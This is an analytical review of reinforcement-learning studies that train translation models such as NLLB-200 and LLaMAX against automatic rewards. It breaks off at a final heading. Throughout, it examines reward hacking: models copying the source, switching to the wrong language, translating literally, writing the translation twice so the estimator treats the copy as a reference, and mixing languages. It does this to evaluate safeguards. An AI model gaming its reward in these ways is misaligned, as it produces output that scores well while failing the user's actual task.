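In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) used GRPO to train NLLB-200 models that translated English into one of six languages and back. The reward was the chrF++ score of the back-translated English against the original, with no embeddings involved. This score measures how well the wording is recovered, and measures meaning only indirectly. Training used 6,000 English sentences and no human translations.

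The same model translated in both directions. According to the paper, training applied to the back-translation step, so the forward translations apparently changed only because both directions share parameters.

The main test compared the forward translations with human references, which the reward did not use. Scores rose for all six languages and both model sizes. Average chrF++ went from 33.5 to 36.5 for the 600-million-parameter model and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, ordinary training on the same round trip reached 35.2, so reinforcement learning accounts for less than half of the gain.

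Training corrected hallucinations in some examples. One English source mentions a country "from which we are separated by only two nations". The original model produced an unrelated Friulian sentence about the need to strengthen "our identity", but after training, the translation closely matched the reference. In a Wolof example, training replaced a repeated phrase with a real translation. Other errors remained, such as a Friulian translation that turned dog treats into bells for dogs.

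A model could raise this reward without translating better in at least three ways:

- **Copying.** If the forward output is the English source, returning it unchanged earns a perfect chrF++ score.
- **Translating word for word.** A literal version of "it's raining cats and dogs" is easy to turn back into the same English words. A natural version may come back as "it's pouring", which shares few of them.
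- **Making errors that cancel out.** If the model used the word for "worst" whenever the source had "best", and reversed the exchange on the way back, the reconstruction would be perfect.

Freezing the back-translator, as in HOMURA, makes it harder for the model to learn errors that back-translation cancels out. Attia and Fikri used a KL penalty but updated its reference model every 16 steps. Such a penalty slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it close to its starting point.

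The higher scores against human references make widespread copying unlikely. Attia and Fikri say they monitored copying and repetition but report no rates for copied or wrong-language output. To check fluency, they measured the translations' probability under separate language models, which rose for five languages and fell slightly for Bhojpuri. These results make nonsense less likely but do not rule out literal translation, which they did not test for directly. They mention the opposite risk, that round-trip rewards may lead to overly free paraphrase.

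One run collapsed when BLEURT replaced chrF++ as the measure of reconstruction for Central Aymara. The reward rose quickly while the forward translations got much worse. The earlier BLEURT collapse had occurred only in translation out of English, but here BLEURT was comparing two English texts. A round trip therefore does not protect training if the model can exploit the metric that scores the reconstruction.

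### Failures that nobody counted

The main failures under embedding rewards were repetition and mixed languages, which are easy to see in the output. No team reported a model that learned to produce fluent text unrelated to the source, which fits the finding that embeddings clearly separate such text from real translations.

No study counted smaller errors of meaning, such as changed names, numbers or negations, before and after training. HOMURA's human accuracy ratings come closest to such a count, but they cover one language pair and give only averages. The Turkish ratings show that similarity and BLEU scores can both rise while people find the translations worse. The Tibetan and NLLB-200 models have no systematic human ratings, so a gradual increase in plausible mistranslations could have gone unnoticed.

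## Training with LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi combined

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB-200 with GRPO on the average of COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE similarity scores. They included LaBSE to guard against fluent but unfaithful translations. Translation improved in all 13 target languages, by up to 5.03 chrF++ points. But they did not train a model without LaBSE, so the results cannot show whether it prevented such translations. In Tibetan, a longer training run ended in near-total collapse.

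### The reward and the two training schedules

For a source x and a candidate translation yᵢ, the reward is

r(x, yᵢ) = ½ [ r_LaBSE(x, yᵢ) + r_COMET(x, yᵢ) ]

where r_LaBSE is the cosine similarity between source and translation and r_COMET is COMET-Kiwi's score, normally between 0 and 1.

The team trained the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200 separately for each target language, with English as the source. They froze the original weights and trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's attention layers. The whole process fits on one 24 GB graphics card.

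At each step, the model samples 12 translations with enough randomness that many of them are poor. When the untrained smaller model sampled this way, its chrF++ score fell from 47.6 to 30.0 for Basque and from 51.0 to 27.9 for Arabic. These groups of 12 therefore probably contain many gross errors, which LaBSE detects well.

The short training schedule ran for about 3,000 steps on the English side of 997 sentences from FLORES-200, a benchmark of professionally translated text. The long one ran for 10,000 steps on 10,000 English news sentences. Neither schedule trained on text in the target language. The team tested the models every 50 steps on 100 sentences and reported results for the best checkpoint of each run.

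### One step with four translations

The table below gives invented scores for a group of four translations. Translation D is a copy of the source, so its similarity is exactly 1. The last four columns give the advantages under different rewards.

| Translation | COMET-Kiwi | LaBSE | COMET-Kiwi alone | Average of both | Average, D set to 0 | Average, D removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
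| B, fluent but wrong | 0.86 | 0.45 | 1.10 | −1.57 | 0.23 | −1.33 |
| C, clumsy | 0.70 | 0.88 | −1.61 | −0.12 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| D, copied source | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.06 | −1.69 | – |

With COMET-Kiwi alone, the fluent mistranslation B has the largest advantage. Averaging the COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE scores gives rewards of 0.86, 0.655, 0.79 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.801 and a standard deviation of 0.093. B's advantage is then (0.655 − 0.801) / 0.093, or −1.57, so training makes B less likely. However, the copy now has the highest reward, at 0.90.

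COMET-Kiwi may not penalise a copy of the source, because its input does not specify which language the output should be in. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* and recommend scoring wrong-language output as zero before averaging over a test set.

That works for evaluation, but in GRPO a zero also changes the advantages of the other translations. In the example, it lowers the group's mean from 0.80 to 0.58. B's reward of 0.655 is now above average, so training reinforces it. In a group of 12 whose other translations had the same average reward, it would take two zeroed copies to put B above the mean.

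Removing the copy before computing the mean avoids the problem, and B's advantage becomes −1.33. But training then no longer directly penalizes copying.

B is an easy case because its similarity is low. A translation with one wrong word might have a similarity of 0.87 and, with the same COMET-Kiwi score of 0.86, a combined reward of 0.865, slightly higher than A's. If the copy were removed, the mistranslation would get the largest advantage in the group, 0.78 compared with 0.63 for A.

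### Choosing the weights

Giving LaBSE more weight strengthens the guard against mistranslation, but it also increases the reward for copying. If w is LaBSE's share of the reward, A scores higher than B once w exceeds 0.08, and the copy scores higher than A once w exceeds 0.17. A scores higher than the translation with one wrong word only when w exceeds 0.57, and at that weight the copy scores far higher than A. The thresholds depend on the invented scores, but the conflict arises whenever similarity is a weighted term and nothing else penalises copies.

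Equal weights also don't give the two scores equal influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one reward Rᵢ and the GRPO advantage A, for large groups:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, Xᵢ is its covariance with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. A reward that varies more within the group therefore tends to dominate the advantage. In the example, LaBSE's standard deviation is 0.211 and COMET-Kiwi's is 0.059. Although both have a weight of one half, the advantage correlates at 0.96 with LaBSE and −0.29 with COMET-Kiwi. Garcia-Estrada's team did not report how much each score varied within their groups, so the actual balance between the two is unknown.

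Ichihara's team observed this kind of imbalance in translation. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, rewarding the sum of BLEURT and a readability score. The readability score varied more than BLEURT. It rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to raise its readability score by answering in English.

MO-GRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them up, so every reward has about the same influence. With it, BLEURT rose to 0.66 and readability to 0.69. In English-to-Chinese translation, ordinary GRPO raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

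However, giving the two rewards equal influence could weaken LaBSE as a safeguard. For the four translations above, the method gives advantages of 0.43, −0.29, −0.63 and 0.50, averaged over the two rewards. B's penalty is much smaller than before, and C, which is clumsy but faithful, now has a larger one.

A different approach is to make one reward conditional on another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that a model often pursues the easier reward however the rewards are weighted, and recommend counting the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested a similar rule on mathematics. When they added an equal reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to nine tokens on average. Its success rate within four attempts was 0.22, compared with 0.63 when they rewarded correctness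 alone. Counting brevity only for correct answers raised the rate to 0.58.

Li's team found that a smaller weight on the easier reward mostly delayed the failure. If no answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of brevity, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight on brevity. The same could happen in translation if all the candidates have nearly the same LaBSE similarity, because COMET-Kiwi alone would then decide their advantages, however small its weight. This is likely when the candidates differ by a single wrong word.

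In the four-translation example, suppose COMET-Kiwi is the reward but counts only if the similarity is at least 0.7. The rewards become 0.82, 0, 0.70 and 0.80, and the advantages 0.71, −1.72, 0.36 and 0.65. B receives a large penalty, and A scores higher than the copy because similarity above the threshold earns nothing extra. But the copy still has a positive advantage, and a translation with a one-word error and a similarity of 0.87 would pass the threshold. Neither Liu's team nor Li's tested their rule on translation.

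### The ranking test before training

Garcia-Estrada's team justify equal weights with a test they ran before training. For each of 50 sentences per language, they scored six candidates: the human translation, four progressively degraded versions of it, and a nonsensical text. They then computed the correlation between the scores and the quality ranks, which run from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). A good scorer gives higher scores to candidates with lower rank numbers, so correlations closer to −1 are better.

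| Target language | LaBSE alone | Both, equal weights | COMET-Kiwi alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 languages, without Tibetan | −0.902 | −0.930 | −0.908 |
| Arabic | −0.923 | −0.964 | −0.937 |
| Yoruba | −0.942 | −0.929 | −0.813 |
| Tibetan | −0.890 | −0.872 | −0.119 |

The combination had the best average, but LaBSE alone did better for Tibetan, Yoruba, Japanese, Traditional Chinese, and Simplified Chinese. COMET-Kiwi alone did slightly better for Turkish and Swahili.

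COMET-Kiwi hardly distinguished human translations from nonsense in Tibetan, probably because the encoder it is built on does not cover the language. The list of covered languages on the model's page, Unbabel's *WMT22 COMETKiwi DA*, leaves out Tibetan and Yoruba but includes the study's other 11 languages. Results for uncovered languages are unreliable, according to the page.

The high correlations are weak evidence that a scorer can correctly rank translations of similar quality. If a scorer spaced its six scores evenly but always put the first degraded version above the human translation, the correlation would still be −0.94. GRPO depends on such rankings when its samples are similar in quality.

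The six candidates also fall on a single scale from good to nonsense. The team did not say how they degraded the four versions, but if each step also made the text less natural, a scorer that measured only fluency could do well. The set included no copy of the source, and apparently no translation chosen to be fluent but wrong, which is the case LaBSE is supposed to catch. The team acknowledges that rewards for translations sampled during training would be a stronger test.

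They also compared the two scores on 5,060 translations by the untrained model into Basque, Bengali, Yoruba and Traditional Chinese. The correlation was 0.528, so one score accounts for about 28% of the variance in the other. The scores are clearly not redundant, but some of the difference may be noise, especially in Yoruba. The correlation therefore does not establish that LaBSE supplies the information about faithfulness that COMET-Kiwi lacks.

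### Gains in 13 languages

The table gives chrF++ scores for the short schedule on 1,012 FLORES-200 sentences not used for training. The scores come from the study's appendix because its main table has different baselines for the same model, such as 52.69 instead of 47.75 for Basque.

| Target language | Baseline, 600M | Gain, 600M | Baseline, 1.3B | Gain, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 13.90 | 3.94 | 14.47 | 5.03 |
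| Basque | 47.75 | 2.44 | 49.88 | 2.57 |
| Swahili | 57.79 | 1.94 | 58.96 | 2.30 |
| Turkish | 52.68 | 0.91 | 56.07 | 1.80 |
| Tibetan | 23.37 | 3.01 | 26.45 | 1.33 |
| Czech | 52.54 | 0.50 | 55.18 | 1.29 |
| Bengali | 45.56 | 1.98 | 47.80 | 1.13 |
| Simplified Chinese | 19.22 | 1.73 | 21.83 | 1.12 |
| Polish | 45.01 | 0.41 | 47.16 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 51.12 | 0.08 | 54.38 | 0.68 |
| Japanese | 23.45 | 0.49 | 25.54 | 0.54 |
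| Belarusian | 38.20 | 0.36 | 40.57 | 0.14 |
| Yoruba | 22.70 | 0.93 | 24.52 | 0.12 |

Every score rose, but many of the gains were small. The average gain was 1.44 points for both model sizes. In the team's small human preference study, annotators clearly preferred the new translations in only one of the four languages tested, Traditional Chinese.

NLLB-200 often confuses Traditional Chinese with Simplified Chinese and mixes the two scripts. Part of the gain of 5.03 could come from using the right characters more consistently, which would raise chrF++ even if the translations were no more faithful. The study does not report how often the scripts were mixed before or after training.

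The long schedule used ten times as many sentences but produced similar average gains on the same test, 1.41 points for the smaller model and 1.47 for the larger. Two scores fell slightly even at the best checkpoint, Arabic by 0.13 points with the smaller model and Yoruba by 0.12 with the larger. On NTREX-128, a benchmark of translated news, the Belarusian score fell by 0.63 points with the smaller model and 0.21 with the larger.

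### Comparison with supervised training

The team also trained the smaller model on the same FLORES-200 sentences with their human translations. These results appear only in the main table, which uses different baselines, so the gains are comparable only within that table. They average 1.13 points for one pass of supervised training, 1.67 for GRPO and 2.08 for three supervised passes. GRPO did better than three passes of supervised training in Basque, Tibetan and Belarusian.

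Supervised training had the advantage of seeing human translations from the same benchmark as the test. But the comparison with a single pass of supervised training favours GRPO, which went through the sentences three times and sampled 12 translations each time.

An experiment that varied the amount of training data gives a cleaner comparison, because both methods started from the same baseline. With 1,000 sentences, the Basque score rose from 47.64 to 48.74 under supervised training and to 48.99 under GRPO. The Traditional Chinese score rose from 14.12 to 16.86 under supervised training and to 16.79 under GRPO. With 250 sentences or fewer, neither method produced a significant gain.

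GRPO can thus achieve much of what a small set of human translations would, which is useful for languages with little translated text. This result holds whether or not LaBSE prevented reward hacking.

### The missing comparison

None of the runs used COMET-Kiwi alone or LaBSE alone, so the claim that LaBSE guards against fluent but unfaithful output is an assumption behind the reward, not a finding. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues leave experiments that separate the two rewards to future work.

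The improvement in all 13 languages does not show that LaBSE helped, because training on a quality estimator alone can also improve translation, as it did in eight of 12 settings in He et al.'s experiments. Nor does it show that LaBSE prevented the collapse that He et al. saw when they trained NLLB-200-1.3B on low-resource pairs. That model failed by writing in the wrong language, which a language-neutral similarity score does not reliably penalise. The two studies also used different estimators and training algorithms, and He et al. trained one model on four translation directions together.

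The need for LaBSE is less obvious in languages that COMET-Kiwi covers, because COMET-Kiwi itself penalizes unrelated text. Zouhar, Chen and their co-authors replaced one system's translations with fluent human sentences about other subjects. Average COMET-Kiwi scores fell from 0.80 to 0.33 for English to German, and from 0.79 to 0.39 for Chinese to English. COMET-Kiwi alone should therefore strongly discourage unrelated sentences, at least in these language pairs. LaBSE might still help with partial hallucinations, or in languages where COMET-Kiwi is unreliable, such as Tibetan.

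The chrF++ gains make it unlikely that the final models often produced unrelated sentences or copied the source, since either would have reduced their overlap with the human translations. But one wrong name or a missing "not" barely changes chrF++, and the study has no count of such errors before and after training.

### Whether weaker baselines gain more

For the larger model, Garcia-Estrada's team reports a rank correlation of +0.67 between baseline and gain, leaving out Traditional Chinese as a special case, so languages with stronger baselines tended to gain more. This contradicts the team's claim that gains tend to be largest where the baseline is weakest and the ranking test gives the clearest results.

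The appendix figures give a slightly lower value, +0.62. For the smaller model, they give −0.10 without Traditional Chinese and −0.29 with it, so there is no consistent pattern. Baselines in different languages are also hard to compare, because chrF++ counts matching characters and words, and each character carries more meaning in scripts such as Chinese. A lower score for Chinese than for Czech does not by itself mean that the Chinese translations are worse.

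The ranking test doesn't predict the gains either. For the larger model, the rank correlation between the strength of the test result and the gain is −0.16. Arabic and Belarusian had the two best test results but gained little. The team describe Traditional Chinese and Tibetan as having above-average test results, but their table shows both below average.

They attribute Arabic's small gains partly to its strong baseline and to COMET-Kiwi's difficulty with Arabic word structure. But Swahili and Turkish had stronger baselines and gained more, and COMET-Kiwi ranked the Arabic candidates better than average.

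There is stronger evidence that the gains depend on the target language. When the team repeated the training with Spanish sources for seven target languages, the languages ranked in much the same order by gain, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Traditional Chinese again gained the most, 4.05 points, and Arabic and Yoruba gained almost nothing. A trial with one source language could therefore give a developer some idea of which target languages would gain most with another, but the developer could not predict the gain from the baseline score.

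### The KL penalty

The team varied the weight β of the KL penalty for Basque and Traditional Chinese, using the smaller model.

| Target language | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 51.14 | 51.03 | 51.23 | 51.14 |
| Traditional Chinese | 19.20 | 18.59 | 18.97 | 18.77 |

The penalty made little difference. The researchers conclude that the LoRA adapter already limits how far the model can drift, and that the quality of the reward determines how much the model can improve.

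The clipping rule in the paper's objective could also explain the result. In standard GRPO, clipping limits how far a translation's probability can move from its value under the model that sampled it. The paper's formula instead uses the model from before GRPO training. If the code follows the formula, training stops reinforcing a translation once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was under that original model, which limits drift even when β is zero.

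The scores are also the best from each run, so they would not show a collapse later in training. The team reported no collapse in either language. The Tibetan run collapsed even with a LoRA adapter and a small KL penalty, so these safeguards are not always enough.

### Suspected reward hacking in Yoruba

With the larger model, Yoruba gained only 0.12 chrF++ points and its COMET-22 score fell by 0.006. Garcia-Estrada's team suggest that this was reward hacking, and that the smaller model did not show it because its limited capacity made a noisy reward harder to exploit.

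The evidence is weak. COMET-22 is a fine-tuned multilingual encoder of the XLM-R type, and *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) lists Yoruba among the languages that XLM-R does not cover. BERTScore rose by 0.003. Supervised training, which has no reward to hack, lowered Yoruba's COMET-22 score much more, by 0.022, so a small drop can have causes other than reward hacking.

There is more reason to suspect reward hacking in Belarusian. With the smaller model, COMET-22 fell by 0.008 and BLEU by 0.34, while chrF++ rose by only 0.36. COMET-Kiwi's encoder does cover Belarusian, so poor language coverage is a less likely explanation. But confirming reward hacking in either language would require showing that the reward rose while human ratings of the translations fell.

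### The Tibetan collapse

On the long schedule, Tibetan improved at first. The best checkpoints gained 2.47 points with the smaller model and 0.68 with the larger. As training continued, chrF++ fell below 2.0 for both models, meaning the output had almost nothing in common with the human translations.

The team blame reward-variance collapse, in which all 12 translations of a sentence come to have nearly the same reward. To compute advantages, they divide by the standard deviation of the rewards plus a small constant ε, set to 0.0001. They argue that as the standard deviation approaches ε, this division turns tiny differences in reward into large updates. The table shows the advantage of a translation whose reward is one standard deviation above the mean.

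| Standard deviation of the rewards | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 |

The formula amplifies small differences, but the advantages do not become unusually large, and they shrink towards zero once the standard deviation falls below ε. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes the same weakening of updates in another application of GRPO. The main danger is therefore in groups whose rewards are close together but still differ by more than ε, where noise may produce normal-sized updates.

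Two other papers support this part of the explanation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's updates grows as the variance of rewards within a group shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation raised the win rate of a model trained on a noisy reward from 57.0% to 61.2% on a general instruction test.

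In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), the same change prevented a collapse in agents trained on simulated household tasks. But Liu and Dong's team found that without the division, their model learned to use software tools correctly but failed to learn the required output format. Garcia-Estrada's team did not test the change on Tibetan.

Noise amplification alone does not explain why Tibetan collapsed and most other languages did not. The reason may be that half of the Tibetan reward came from COMET-Kiwi, which failed the Tibetan ranking test and barely tracked quality. Early in training, when the samples differed greatly, LaBSE could have guided the model towards better translations. As the samples became more alike, COMET-Kiwi's errors could have determined which ones were reinforced.

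Yoruba fits this explanation. When the source language was Spanish, the Yoruba model ended training 3.43 points below its baseline, although its best checkpoint was slightly above it. Tibetan and Yoruba are the only two of the 13 languages that COMET-Kiwi's encoder does not cover, and the only two for which the team report a collapse. Two languages are too few to prove the cause, and the study does not include samples of the collapsed output or show how the reward changed during training. If the reward kept rising as chrF++ fell, the collapse would count as over-optimisation.

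Garcia-Estrada's team recommends stopping early, at the checkpoint that does best on held-out sentences. They seem to have chosen checkpoints by chrF++, so deciding when to stop still requires some human translations.

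## Experiments that add one safeguard at a time

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues never trained a model without LaBSE, so their results could not show what it prevented. Liu and colleagues made that kind of comparison in *Mending the Holes*, with different safeguards. They trained three versions of a model: one with a quality estimator as the only reward, one with a language check added, and one with a further reward for matching individual words. With the estimator alone, 92% of the model's output was in the wrong language. The language check stopped this, and word matching brought the translations closer to human ones in length and wording.

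### What the estimator let through

The estimator was a version of MetricX-24 that works with or without a reference. Its scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best and a minor error lowers the score by about one point. The paper shows several outputs that the estimator scored too leniently. One English source, which was to be translated into Chinese, says that the doorbell company Ring began because its founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop.

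| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Chinese: the company's main business was attracting customers with a doorbell, which hung at the garage entrance | −3.70 |
| Japanese: an accurate translation | −3.59 |
| English: a wordier version of the source | −0.66 |

Liu and colleagues classify the Chinese output as over-translation. It is also fluent but unfaithful, since it replaces the source's claim with a different one. MetricX deducted less for this than for four minor errors. It gave its best score to the English output, which is not a translation.

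### How word matching works

The full reward, called WALAR, has two cases:

r = −25 if the output is in the wrong language

r = MetricX + 20 × F1 otherwise

F1 measures how completely the words of the two sentences match, and normally lies between 0 and 1. An output in the wrong language can therefore never score higher than one in the right language. (A fixed penalty like this also raises the advantages of the other translations in a GRPO group, as the four-translation example showed.)

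To match words, the method uses BGE-M3, an embedding model that covers more than 100 languages and gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. For each source word, the method turns its similarities to all the words in the translation into shares that add up to 1. It then does the same for each word in the translation, using its similarities to the source words. Two words match if both shares exceed 0.001.

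If a source of m words and a translation of n words have M matched pairs, precision is M/n, the share of words in the translation that have a counterpart in the source. Invented words lower it. Recall is M/m, the share of words in the source that have a counterpart in the translation, so omissions lower it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2M/(m + n). The table shows idealised cases for a ten-word source.

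| Translation | Matched pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward from F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words, complete | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| The same with five invented words | 10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 16.0 |
| Only half of the content, in five words | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 13.3 |
| Ten words, one replaced by its opposite | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

The last row shows a limit of the method. Because the shares are relative, a word matches its nearest counterpart even if the two differ in meaning. In "The worst food in the world is Portuguese", "worst" would probably match "melhor", the Portuguese for "best", because no other word in the sentence is closer. Word matching can detect additions and omissions, but MetricX has to detect mistranslated words.

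Like round-trip rewards, word matching may also favour literal translations of idioms over natural ones.

### Three rewards for the same model

The comparison used LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model trained to translate among more than 100 languages. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 254,000 news sentences without translations, sampling eight outputs per sentence. The training data covered 1,016 translation directions. They tested each version in 1,414 directions, into and out of seven languages: English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. In these tests, they gave XCOMET access to a reference and assigned its minimum score to outputs in the wrong language.

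| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU, out of the seven | spBLEU, into the seven | XCOMET, out of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83.02 | 15.73 | 18.81 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.00 | 1.47 | 3.27 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.09 | 12.38 | 13.71 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.24 | 18.11 | 20.87 | 70.25 |
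| Human translations | 0.00% | 62.04 | – | – | – |

The language check made the largest difference. Without it, the model stopped translating into most of the requested languages. The short outputs in that run don't necessarily mean that content was missing, because tokenizers usually use fewer tokens for English than for less common languages.

With the language check, the model wrote in the right language but had a lower spBLEU than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to over-translation. The output lengths only partly support that explanation, because the untrained model's outputs were even longer, averaging 83 tokens, and its spBLEU was higher. Over-translation could still explain the drop if a few very long outputs raised the untrained model's average while the trained model added a little padding to most sentences, but the paper doesn't report how the lengths were distributed.

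Adding word matching brought the average length close to that of the human translations. It also raised spBLEU by 5.7 points for translation from the seven languages and by 7.2 points for translation into them. This is the best evidence so far that an embedding-based reward can correct a fault that a quality estimator encourages or leaves in place.

It is less clear that the benefit depends on embeddings. The length filter in RAFT+ also excludes padded translations, using only a ratio. Liu's experiment has no run with a length limit in place of word matching, so a simpler rule might have achieved part of the gain. It also has no run with word matching but no language check. Such a run would probably fail, because a copy of the source matches the source word for word and gets a full score, as it does from LaBSE.

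### The weight of word matching, and which metric to trust

The team also varied the weight of F1 in the reward. The table gives averages over both groups of directions on separate validation sentences. A weight of 0 leaves only MetricX and the language check.

| Weight of F1 | spBLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
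| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

As the weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU improved at every step while MetricX got worse at nearly every step. The researchers chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more. They argue that a metric with fixed rules is more reliable for languages with little data, and that training against one learned metric may inflate scores on other learned metrics.

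MetricX gives the weakest evidence here because the model trained against it, so the MetricX score should be best when nothing else affects the reward. Supplying a reference at test time changes MetricX's input but not its network.

XCOMET was not part of the reward, but it misses some of the same errors as the metric that was. It gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation of an English sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese. The language rule used in testing would have caught that output, but not every error that both metrics miss.

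spBLEU has a bias of its own. It favours translations whose length and wording resemble the reference, and word matching encourages a similar length and literal wording. Some of the improvement could therefore come from style and not from better adequacy.

The evidence is strongest for raising the weight from 0 to 5, because two different metrics improved. That change raised spBLEU by 5.4 points, about 80% of the total gain, and XCOMET also rose slightly. From 5 to 20, spBLEU gained another 1.4 points but XCOMET lost 1.5, so preferring 20 to 5 depends on trusting spBLEU. At 25, all three scores fell. The paper does not explain the sudden drop in spBLEU, and it reports only one set of results for each weight.

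Another comparison suggests that reinforcement learning somewhat inflated XCOMET, a learned metric. The researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and fine-tuned LLaMAX on the results. This raised spBLEU over all 1,414 directions from 17.27 to 18.82 and XCOMET from 64.97 to 67.27. Reinforcement learning with GRPO and the same reward reached 19.49 and 71.34, which is only 0.67 points higher than fine-tuning on spBLEU but 4.07 points higher on XCOMET. The additional XCOMET gain could be real improvement that spBLEU misses, but over-optimisation would produce the same pattern.

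Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, also scored the translations using reference translations. Its average score rose from 57.25 before training to 67.03 after training with the full reward, on a scale where 66 means a good translation with minor problems. It did not score the runs with fewer safeguards, so its scores cannot show which metric ranks those runs correctly.

The full reward helped other models less. It raised average spBLEU by 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and 0.96 for TranslateGemma-4B, a small translation model from Google. The team did not repeat the three-way comparison on either model, so the contribution of each safeguard is known only for LLaMAX.

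### Writing the translation twice

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned a different exploit when MetricX was its only reward. It wrote its translation, then a line introducing a Chinese translation, and then the same text again. By the end of training, every output had this form.

Liu and colleagues trace the exploit to the estimator's design. Some of MetricX's training inputs had only a source and a translation, while others had a reference after the translation. When a translation is repeated, MetricX apparently treats the second copy as a reference, which matches the first exactly. In the paper's example, the source is about USA Gymnastics, but the Chinese text never mentions gymnastics. The doubled version still scored −2.91 on MetricX and 89.97 on XCOMET, which has a similar design.

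The larger models did not develop this habit. A limit on length would block it, but word matching might not, because the formula as printed lets one source word match two words of the translation. Suppose the translation of a ten-word source has ten words and appears twice. If each source word matches a word in both copies, there are 20 pairs, and F1 is 2 × 20 / (10 + 20), or 1.33. Both parts of the reward would then be higher for the doubled translation than for the single one. The average length of 65 tokens shows that LLaMAX did not do this on any large scale.

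### Copied words

Word matching also created a new incentive to copy words from the source, because a copied word has a very similar vector to the original and so counts as a match. In preliminary experiments, this led to code-switching, where the output mixes words from two languages. GlotLID, the language identifier in the reward, often failed to detect the code-switching because most of each sentence was still in the right language.

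The remedy was MaskLID, a tool that finds the foreign segments in a mixed-language sentence. WALAR removes these segments before matching words, so copied words don't count as matches. If a translation copies two of ten words and the other eight match, precision stays at 1 but recall falls to 0.8. F1 is then 0.89, and the reward is 2.2 points lower than for a complete translation. MetricX still scores the full output, including the copied words.

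The final model wrote in the wrong language slightly more often than the model trained with the language check alone (4.44% against 3.96%). The difference may be a remaining effect of the copying incentive or just noise. GlotLID also measured these rates, so it could have missed the same kinds of mixed sentences that it missed during training.

### Language checks without embeddings

Ichihara and colleagues tested a language check by itself. In their English-to-Chinese experiment, Llama-3.2-3B had learned to raise its readability score by not writing in Chinese. They retrained it, giving a very poor readability score to any output that a language identifier did not recognise as Chinese.

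| Training method | Not Chinese, without penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred to the untrained model, without penalty | Preferred to the untrained model, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The preferences come from GPT-4o-mini. With the penalty, ordinary GRPO did about as well as MO-GRPO did without it. The penalty also raised ordinary GRPO's BLEURT score from 0.62 to 0.70, while the untrained model scored 0.69. A simple patch can be as effective as a new algorithm if the developer already knows the exploit and can detect it automatically.

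A language check can only catch differences that its language identifier detects. In *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrero Castelló (2026) trained TranslateGemma-4B to translate Spanish into Valencian, a variety of Catalan that usually has the same language code as the standard form. One reward combined chrF with a classifier that estimated whether a person had written the text. The classifier was trained only on standard Catalan, and training against it replaced Valencian forms such as "seua" ("his" or "her") with standard ones such as "seva". Where the two varieties differ, the share of Valencian forms fell from 41.0% to 15.9%, a change that an identifier treating both as Catalan would have missed.

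A second reward, without the classifier, combined chrF, COMET and a measure of varied vocabulary, and subtracted 1 for an exact copy of the source. Copying is a particular risk here because Spanish and Valencian share so much vocabulary that an untranslated sentence can resemble the reference. BLEU rose to 62.16, from 60.16 after supervised training, and 36.2% of the contrasting forms were Valencian. But Guerrero Castelló did not train a model without the copy penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown. The penalty also does not apply to a copy with one word changed.

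### BLEU as a safeguard

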